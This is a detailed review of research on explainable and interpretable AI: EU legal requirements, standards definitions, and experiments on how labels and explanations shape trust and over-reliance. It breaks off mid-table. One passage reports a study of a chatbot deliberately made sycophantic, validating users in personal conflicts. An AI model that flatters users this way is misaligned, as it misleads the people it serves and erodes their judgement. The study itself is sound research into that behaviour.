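Researchers test whether explanations are faithful to the model more often than whether people can use them. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, though only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. A bank that buys a well-studied explanation method may therefore have some evidence that the method's scores reflect its network, but none that its customers can use them.

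People who apply these methods don't always check faithfulness either. Eight of the 34 people surveyed had either not evaluated it or assumed it. Ease of implementation or good documentation influenced 18 people's choice of method, popularity influenced 16, and rigorous research behind the method influenced ten. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen said they had difficulty explaining their results to end users. About three-quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, although people who had found them useless may have been less likely to answer the survey.

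### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act uses both "interpret" and "explain", but for different people. Article 13 concerns those who use a high-risk system in their work, such as a bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness. The system's supplier must make it transparent enough for the bank to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must also provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks.

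"Interpret" here means making sense of an output, such as knowing what a 32% risk of default implies for a loan decision. This is close to Broniatowski's use of the word in his report for NIST and quite far from Rudin's. The bank could meet this requirement with a black box if the supplier gave it enough information to use the scores properly.

Under Article 86, the refused applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision was based on a high-risk system, has a legal or similarly serious effect on her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain the whole network.

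An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so the postponement may delay it in practice too.

EU data protection law already gives an applicant the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision about her. The Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) that this information must describe the procedure actually applied. An explanation from a surrogate model would therefore presumably not be enough if its reasons were wrong.

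The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation. The court also said that a company can't refuse to provide the information just because it considers it a trade secret. The company has to give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

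ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terms, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. According to a note in the standard, this is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action. The bank's network could therefore be explainable in this sense and still make bad loan decisions.

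An earlier ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, from 2020, defined explainability as the level of understanding of how a system arrived at a particular result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. These definitions resemble the rough convention that Dhaini and colleagues found among their interviewees.

None of these laws or definitions requires anyone to understand a model completely. Article 86 limits the explanation to the main elements of a decision, and the 2022 standard limits it to the important factors. The definition in the 2020 report refers to a "level" of understanding, so a system can be more or less explainable. A bank claiming to follow that definition would still have to say how much its customers understood.

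## Whether wording changes trust

People rate a decision-making system differently when researchers change only its name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence, comparing names such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". The study did not test "explainable" or "interpretable", so it makes it plausible that these words affect trust but does not show that they do.

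### Ten names without a description

In their first study, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each saw one of ten names that researchers have used for automated decision systems. The names were "algorithm", "automated system", "artificial intelligence", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "technical system", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants learned nothing else about the system. They rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could picture it and how complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and capable it was.

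The name affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36% for how easily people could picture the system, 18% for capability, 14% each for controllability and humanlike qualities, and 11% for complexity. The largest effects aren't surprising, since most people have seen a computer and few have seen machine learning. "Computer" was rated 4.23 for capability and "artificial intelligence" 4.01, but "sophisticated statistical model" was rated only 3.44, the lowest of the ten names, even though it includes the word "sophisticated".

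The same people then rated whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. The name made no detectable difference to these ratings. The average rating for each name was within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale, about the size of the statistical error. Ratings differed by up to 1.8 points between tasks, because people thought the systems were good at predicting the weather and bad at diagnosing mental illness, whatever they were called. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human led people to treat every name as "not a human".

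### Six names in two workplaces

In the second study, 622 people each read a short text about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system assigns factory workers to check machine parts, using data on past breakdowns. In the other, a system evaluates customer-service staff by analysing the content and tone of their calls. Langer and colleagues took both texts from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had called the system an "algorithm", and substituted one of six names or "a manager". Participants answered one question about trust and one about fairness, each on a scale from 1 to 7. These were the average ratings:

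| Name in the text | Trust: evaluating staff | Trust: assigning work | Fairness: evaluating staff | Fairness: assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager (human) | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
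| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

Of the six names for a system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning work. The most trusted name therefore depends on what the system is used for.

Researchers compare effects across studies by dividing the gap between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. For evaluating staff, the gap in trust between "sophisticated statistical model" and "artificial intelligence" is 1.19 points, or about 0.97 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of name. For assigning work, trust is 0.34 points higher for "artificial intelligence", or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. Trust in that task is also higher for "computer program" than for "sophisticated statistical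 model", by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The figure of 0.97 is probably too high. Each combination of name and task had only 40 to 48 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Six names also make fifteen pairs, and the largest of fifteen noisy differences tends to overstate the true one. Even if the figure is accurate, the task mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating staff, about twice the largest gap between names.

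Participants also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal and whether the procedure was free of bias. The names had no significant effect on the average of these answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that a name might raise the answer to one question and lower another, so the effects cancel out. If so, the effects on trust and fairness may be partly due to each being measured with a single question.

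Langer and colleagues also argue that the choice of name could determine whether a study confirms earlier research. Min Kyung Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager when either one assigned work. Langer and colleagues found the same when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager under the other four names, including "algorithm", the word Lee used. Since both studies used that word, the name can't explain why their results for it differ. A difference between the samples, or chance, seems more likely.

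All of these results come from laypeople rating short texts. None of them used a system or had anything to lose by trusting it, and Langer and colleagues say that they can draw only tentative conclusions about behaviour. They also expect names to matter less when people know more about a system, such as that it was right in 95% of test cases. The participants were in much the same position as a refused loan applicant who has read only the bank's website, unlike a loan officer who has worked with the model for a year.

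### "Trustworthy", "certified" and "verified"

The ten names are mostly nouns for different kinds of technology, so people can reasonably picture a robot differently from a statistical model. "Explainable" and "interpretable" are adjectives that attribute a desirable quality to a technology. Experiments that add a favourable adjective or a seal to the same system are therefore a closer comparison, and most have found little effect on trust.

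Some philosophers argue that only people can deserve trust, and that we should call machines reliable instead. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, compared these adjectives. They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three texts about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The texts were identical except for the adjective and words derived from it.

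The adjective had no significant effect on how confident people would feel using the system or learning to drive with it, or on how responsible they held the AI for what happened. It also didn't significantly affect their overall acceptance of the technology or their answers to a question about general trust. Answers did differ on two of the eight acceptance questions, with people who read "trustworthy" agreeing more that the technology would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003).

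The first of these is weak evidence. With eight independent questions and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The second result would still be statistically significant after correcting for the eight questions asked, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge another explanation. Their definition of trustworthy AI included the phrase "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have just remembered the definition.

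In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) gave 954 people either a humanlike or a plain description of fictitious AI systems and found that, overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems with humanlike descriptions. The kind of product, combined with the kind of humanlike language, seemed to matter more. This fits Langer and colleagues' finding that the same name can help in one task and hurt in another.

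Results for certificates are mixed. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) reports evidence from 12 interviews and a census-representative survey of 302 people that such labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively. But in an experiment in *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood seals for mathematical verification least, but verification was what they wanted most. Similarly, a customer might want to see the word "explainable" on a bank's website without knowing what it commits the bank to.

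### Feeling that one understands

A label could also make people surer that they understand a system without making them trust it more. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found this pattern when they asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. Some people got a human adviser. The others got an AI called FinBot, which came with no information about quality checks, with a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, or with the claim that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

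Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and these differences were not significant. The average investment rose from about €51,700 with no information to €56,000 with the proof, which wasn't significant either. The median investment rose from €50,000 to €65,000, but a rank-based test found no significant difference. The data are too noisy to rule out an effect. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers puts the true change in the average investment between a fall of €3,000 and a rise of €12,000.

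People's belief that they understood FinBot did change. Tausch and colleagues measured it with seven statements, including "I have an idea of how [the system] works". The average rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. The total rise was about half a standard deviation, much larger than any difference in trust.

The rise in confidence could be the beginning of overconfidence, because people learn almost nothing about how a program chooses investments from a statement that someone has proved it correct. But the statements also described the system's purpose and limits, and the text about the proof mentioned both guarantees and limits. Tausch and colleagues didn't test what people knew, so the increase may have been partly justified.

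The two texts also included warnings. One told people that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and the other that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. A bank that puts "explainable" on its website is unlikely to add such a warning, so labels might raise trust more in practice than they did here.

Descriptions can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was adapting the task to help them, although no AI was involved. In two experiments with 369 and 100 people, those who believed this expected to do better, and their expectations stayed higher after they had finished. Negative descriptions don't seem to remove the effect, since people in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one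 will do* (2023) kept high expectations of a sham AI even when the researchers described it unfavourably. These experiments suggest that "AI" might raise confidence more than the "explainable" in front of it, although believing that an AI is helping is a bigger difference than reading a different adjective.

### Ratings can change when decisions don't

Even when a label changes trust, it may not change what people do with a system's advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the banner above the conversation differed. One group saw no banner, one saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and one saw a warning that it might agree with them even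 when they were wrong. A fourth group saw that warning and a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered ratings of trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust. But people who had read a warning were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who hadn't, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small drop, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, in how right people felt.

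Ibrahim and colleagues measured intentions to apologise, not actual apologies. Their result is still a good reason not to treat a change in trust ratings as a change in reliance. If the word "explainable" raised a loan officer's trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, she might still follow the model's wrong outputs as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding how the system works, which could lead them to rely more on its advice. They didn't test this, but it would fit the higher confidence that Tausch and colleagues found.

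### The missing experiment on the two words

Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the web found no experiment that compares "explainable" with "interpretable". They also found none in which only some participants were told that a system was "explainable" or "transparent" while everyone saw the same explanation. The searches were not exhaustive, so such experiments may exist.

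Researchers have asked people how much they value interpretability and explainability. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found positive attitudes to interpretable AI across seven studies with 2,475 people, who considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members, who considered "explainability". They preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability at least as much. The different results don't establish a wording effect, because the projects also differed in their scenarios and methods, and the jurors deliberated for five days.

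A direct test could use the bank's network. All participants would see the same 20 loan applications, predictions and SHAP charts. A third would read that the predictions come from an "explainable AI model", a third from an "interpretable AI model", and a third from an "AI model". The researchers shouldn't define the words, because a definition could produce the effect by itself, as it may have done for Dorsch and Deroy.

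The neutral label is necessary because equal results for the two adjectives could mean that both raised trust or that neither did. If both raised it by the same amount, people probably treat each word as general praise. If one raised it more, people might expect different things from the two words, as the first two views assume. To check, the researchers could ask participants at the end whether they had expected the charts to give the model's real reasons.

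Suppose the network is wrong about six of the 20 applicants. The main measure would be how often people follow it in those six cases. The other 14 matter too, because a label that made people follow the network more often in every case would help them when the network is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Participants would then predict the network's output for several new applicants and say how sure they were. If "explainable" raised their certainty but not their accuracy, the word itself would be making them overconfident. Experiments that vary the explanation can't isolate the word's effect, because they change what people see as well as what they are told.

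The researchers should also ask about trust before anyone sees a chart. The label could affect trust at that stage even if the effect disappears once people see the chart, and a refused applicant may never see more than the label.

The researchers should sample laypeople and practitioners separately. Most applicants have probably never thought about the difference between the two words, while data scientists may have learned Rudin's usage or the reverse. If half the data scientists expected more from "interpretable" and half expected more from "explainable", the average effect could be zero even though the wording affected everyone's expectations. The researchers should therefore ask practitioners afterwards what they take each word to mean.

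The experiment would have to be large. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, this gives about 390 people in each group, and for 0.1 about 1,570. If half the people in one group follow a particular wrong output, a difference of 0.2 means that about 60% in the other group do, and 0.1 means about 55%. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to detect 0.15 and recruited 700 people for each banner, which agrees with the formula.

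A study comparing three labels would therefore need about 1,180 laypeople to detect a difference of 0.2 and about 4,700 to detect a difference of 0.1. Testing all three pairs of labels would require a stricter threshold to limit false positives. With the simplest correction, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 520 people per group instead of 390.

An online panel can supply that many laypeople, but practitioners are harder to find. If researchers divided 34 people, the number in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, among three labels, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.2 standard deviations. That is larger than any gap in trust or fairness that Langer and colleagues found between two names for a system. Each practitioner could instead judge several similar models with different labels. If a person's answers under two labels correlated at 0.5, about 200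 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But participants would see the labels change and might guess the experiment's purpose.

Finding no difference would also be useful if the groups were large enough. If 390 people saw each label and average reliance was identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.14 to +0.14 standard deviations. The bank could then conclude that changing the word would have at most a small effect on how often people follow its network's mistakes.

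## What explanations do to users' confidence

The chart beside each prediction may lead a loan officer to trust the bank's network too much, whatever the bank calls the network. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same description of a model but varying the amount or kind of information people see about how it works. In several of these experiments, people with more information followed bad predictions more often. In others, explanations changed little or made people more suspicious.

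### True information about a bad model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used the records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam in the 1990s to build a deliberately unfair model. The model ignores grades and class rank, and predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass.

The model's predictions are correct for 93.7% of the candidates, but predicting a pass for everybody would be correct for 94.8%, the share who passed. The two sets of predictions differ only for Black men, so for every 1,000 candidates the model wrongly fails 11 more Black men than it rightly fails.

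Correll and colleagues recruited 83 people online, divided them into three groups, and showed them eight candidates. All three groups saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. One group of 28 saw nothing else. A group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 also saw those statistics, along with charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

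Both reliance and stated trust rose with extra information. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw least. The middle group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either.

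The extra information also seems to have distracted people from the discrimination. In the group that saw the least information, 12 of 28 people wrote that something might be wrong with how the model treated race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. That group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7, while the other two rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

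With groups of 28, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the true effects may well be smaller than the measured ones. Correll and colleagues also chose an extreme case and left out information that would have exposed the model, such as scores for the importance of each input. A faithful SHAP chart would have attributed all the influence to race and gender and none to grades. The experiment is therefore better evidence about selective information than about explanations in general. A bank could still mislead its loan officers this way without telling them anything false, and perhaps without meaning to.

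### Reading too much into an accurate explanation

Explanations can also mislead people when nobody intends them to. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease from facts such as glucose level, age and body mass index (BMI). The model was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99.

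Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart ranking the inputs by overall importance, a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary, and a counterfactual. Because both models were simple, Xuan and colleagues could make sure every explanation was faithful.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false. For example, the importance chart might show that glucose matters most to the model, but it doesn't show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer to a statement about the effect of BMI is "cannot infer".

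| Explanation | Correct about the settled statement | Correct about the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from Xuan and colleagues' regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on the open statement for three of the four explanations. People understood the plot and the importance chart best and found them easiest, but also over-interpreted them most.

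Average confidence was 72 for the settled statements and 67 for the open ones. That is high for questions that only about a quarter of people answered correctly. People who were right were more confident than people who were wrong when the explanation settled the statement, but less confident when it left the statement open. The latter difference was significant only for the importance chart and the model itself.

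The test may account for some of this. People who answer "cannot infer" may report low confidence because they feel they are expressing doubt. Someone who answers that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes may be relying on prior knowledge of diabetes instead of misreading the chart. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations raised anyone's confidence. It did not measure trust or reliance.

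Xuan and colleagues connect their findings to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something in far more depth than they do. Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Xuan and colleagues cite Chromik and colleagues, who found that people overestimate what they learn about a model from feature attributions for single predictions. A loan officer who has looked at twenty SHAP charts may think she knows how the network treats debt in general, though each chart describes one applicant.

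Choosing an interpretable model doesn't remove this problem. People noticed an explanation's limits less often for the decision tree than for the logistic regression, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues think people may over-interpret a model more readily when it looks easy to understand.

### Explanations with no content

If explanations reassure people just by being there, an empty explanation should work about as well as a real one. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if she gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". But Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert note in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019) that a real reason worked better when the request had larger consequences.

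*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in people using a program that gives nutrition advice. Each of the 30 participants saw a real explanation, an empty one or none. The paper reports that empty explanations may produce levels of stated trust similar to those produced by real ones. The "may" is appropriate because, with about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a whole standard deviation.

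Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a study in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often, and another in which such explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when its prediction came with a plausible but largely unrelated explanation than when it came with none.

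Bad explanations can even make people trust a model too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations varied in how much sense they made to humans. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

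One possible reason for the conflict is that people can recognise a bad explanation in some tasks but not in others. People can see when an image classifier has highlighted the sky instead of the dog, but a refused loan applicant can't check the bank's list of reasons, because she doesn't know how the network weighs debt against length of employment. Tests of understanding may detect differences between explanations that trust ratings miss, since *Beyond Satisfaction* also reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after empty ones.

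### Whether transparent models help people catch mistakes

Rudin's case for interpretable models rests partly on the hope that people who can follow a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model had either two inputs or eight, and the two versions' predictions matched for nearly every apartment.

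The two-input model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights could have used them to spot this error. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the overestimate less than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

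On ordinary apartments, people followed the transparent two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box, which is evidence against the idea that the visible weights made them trust the model too much. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the transparent model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second, the difference was smaller and not significant.

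Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers drew people's attention away from the odd layout of the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. In the fourth, with 800 people, those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and showing them the weights made no significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse.

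Over-reliance can therefore come from distraction as well as from trust. A bank could reduce it by flagging unusual applications, or by asking loan officers for their own estimate before showing them the network's. But transparency also helped in these experiments. People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at predicting its output, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights to find apartments that the model would get wrong.

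### What people say and what they do

Papenmeier and colleagues measured stated trust and reliance in the same people and got opposite results for the two. They analysed data from 286 people who decided whether tweets were offensive, first on their own and then with predictions from a classifier. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some people saw the words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, others saw random words highlighted, and others saw no highlighting.

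Papenmeier and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people about their trust. They also measured the rate at which people switched to the prediction when their own answer was correct and the prediction was wrong.

| Highlighted words | Stated trust, 97% classifier | Followed its mistakes | Stated trust, 76% classifier | Followed its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | 2.7 | 36% | 2.6 | 12% |
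| Random | 2.7 | 17% | 2.2 | 13% |
| None | 3.0 | 6% | 2.6 | 11% |

With the 97% classifier, people who saw the most influential words highlighted reported less trust than people who saw no highlighting, but they followed its mistakes six times as often. Researchers using only the questionnaire might have concluded that the explanations made people more careful.

The figures for reliance are uncertain, though. A classifier this accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so 36% is roughly 11 people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues say that this measure varied a lot and needs further testing. Accuracy affected stated trust more than highlighting did, and people gave the 3% classifier low ratings with or without an explanation.

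Other experiments also show a gap between trust and behaviour. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people read an AI's assessments of health claims, and their stated trust was only weakly to moderately correlated with how much they changed their minds. The correlation was weaker still when the AI's explanation was plausible. People can distrust a system in general and still find a particular argument convincing.

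*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often. This helped when the AI was right and they would otherwise have ignored it, but hurt when their own judgement was better, and the two effects cancelled out. The study suggests that people given explanations over-relied on the AI partly because of better understanding and higher trust.

The kind of explanation can matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance and found that people given counterfactuals with a range of values relied on the AI more than people given no explanation. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect. When the researchers hid key facts about the cases, all groups relied on the AI most of the time and at similar rates.

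Much of the medical research can't reveal a gap between users' trust in a system and their reliance on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, which it defines as perceived confidence in a system's competence, and only two that measured reliance.

### Results from clinicians and from a loan game

Clinicians can check a prediction against their own training, so they may use explanations better than laypeople do. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep-medicine professionals to each mark brief awakenings in about twelve hours of recordings. The professionals worked unaided, with a neural network's predictions, or with those predictions plus information about the signals that influenced each prediction and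 the network's confidence in it. Kraft and colleagues call the last of these "white-box" assistance, though Rudin would call it a black box with a post hoc explanation.

When the professionals used the network to review their own finished work, the version with explanations improved their detection of individual awakenings by a median of about 30% compared with the version without them. Most participants preferred to have the network's help from the start, which also took less time than reviewing. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

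This is encouraging evidence that experts can benefit from explanations, but eight people is a very small sample. One of Kraft and colleagues' two measures of accuracy was also the clinical standard used to train the network, so participants could have scored better on it by copying the network more often. The researchers asked about trust and measured performance, but neither directly measures over-reliance.

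The earlier clinical studies that Kraft and colleagues summarise had mixed results. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that clear and clinically relevant explanations often raised clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or overly technical ones could lower it. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. In their earlier work, clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but sometimes relied on it anyway.

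In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan-approval game with an accurate AI and a poor one. Average stated trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a chart of important inputs, and 4.22 when people could ask the system questions. Sunny reports that people accepted the poor AI's decisions more readily when they could interpret its reasoning, which would be a clear case of over-trust.

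The study split 15 people into four groups, so each group had only about four. Detecting even a medium-sized difference between two groups, half a standard deviation, would take about 63 people in each, so the paper can't be right that 15 people were enough. Sunny calls the results exploratory, and they are too weak to support any conclusions about real loan officers.

More detail doesn't always produce more trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue system more when they read why the system had chosen one action instead of another than when they read a full explanation. The people in Correll and colleagues' experiment may therefore have responded to the particular charts and profiles they saw, not just to the amount of information.

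### Explanations compared with labels

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main influence on it. The correlation can't show how much of the trust was warranted.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined experiments on classification tasks. People did better with an AI and its explanations than without them, but the explanations were not the decisive reason, and their effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. If explanations tend to raise trust but add little to performance, some of the extra trust is probably unwarranted. This is only a rough inference, because the two analyses address different questions and may cover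 different studies.

Most of the experiments on explanations used the same label for the model with every participant. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, for example, all three groups read about an "AI system", so the label can't explain why people who saw more information trusted the system more. The bank could therefore create over-trust with misleading charts even if it never used the word "explainable". But because these experiments didn't vary the label, they can't rule out that labels also affect trust.

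Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed a label in their third experiment, calling the eight-input black box a "Human Expert" for 197 people and a "Model" for 198. Both groups followed its predictions about equally closely. The researchers think this was because people could judge the predictions for themselves over twelve apartments. In earlier studies that had found a difference, people knew nothing about the predictions' quality. Calling a model a human is a much bigger change than replacing "interpretable" with "explainable".

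Comparing effect sizes across studies doesn't show whether trust depends more on the information people get about a system or on what the system is called. Based on the statistics that Correll and colleagues report, trust differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups with the most and least information. The largest gap that Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues found between two names for a system was similar. Both figures come from small groups and are probably too high, and the experiments used different systems and asked different questions about trust.

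The label "explainable" and the explanation itself could also strengthen each other's effect. A loan officer who has read that the network is "explainable" might take a SHAP chart as the whole story, while one who has read only that it is a "model" might treat the same chart as a rough guide. Researchers could test this by dividing people into four groups, one for each combination of label and chart or no chart, and counting how often each group follows the network's mistakes. They would need about 780 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the label changed the chart's effect by 0.2 standard deviations.

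## Overconfidence among data scientists

The bank's data scientists have to judge whether its network is fit to use before a loan officer sees it. They know much more about machine learning than most people in the experiments on explanations. Even so, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which tested how data scientists use tools such as SHAP, concluded that they over-trust and misuse them.

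Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. Five of the six problems they found concerned data, such as missing values that someone had filled in badly. The sixth was that it is hard to improve a model by studying only a few of its mistakes. They then built all six problems into a realistic task.

### Six problems in a census dataset

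The task used US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists from a large technology company each received the data, the trained model, a tool for understanding it and a printed tutorial. Six worked with a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model with one curve per input. The other five used SHAP to explain a black-box model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

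| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Data out of date | Asked whether the 1994 model would work now, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled missing values | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
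| Redundant columns | Included education twice, in two formats | 3 of 11 |
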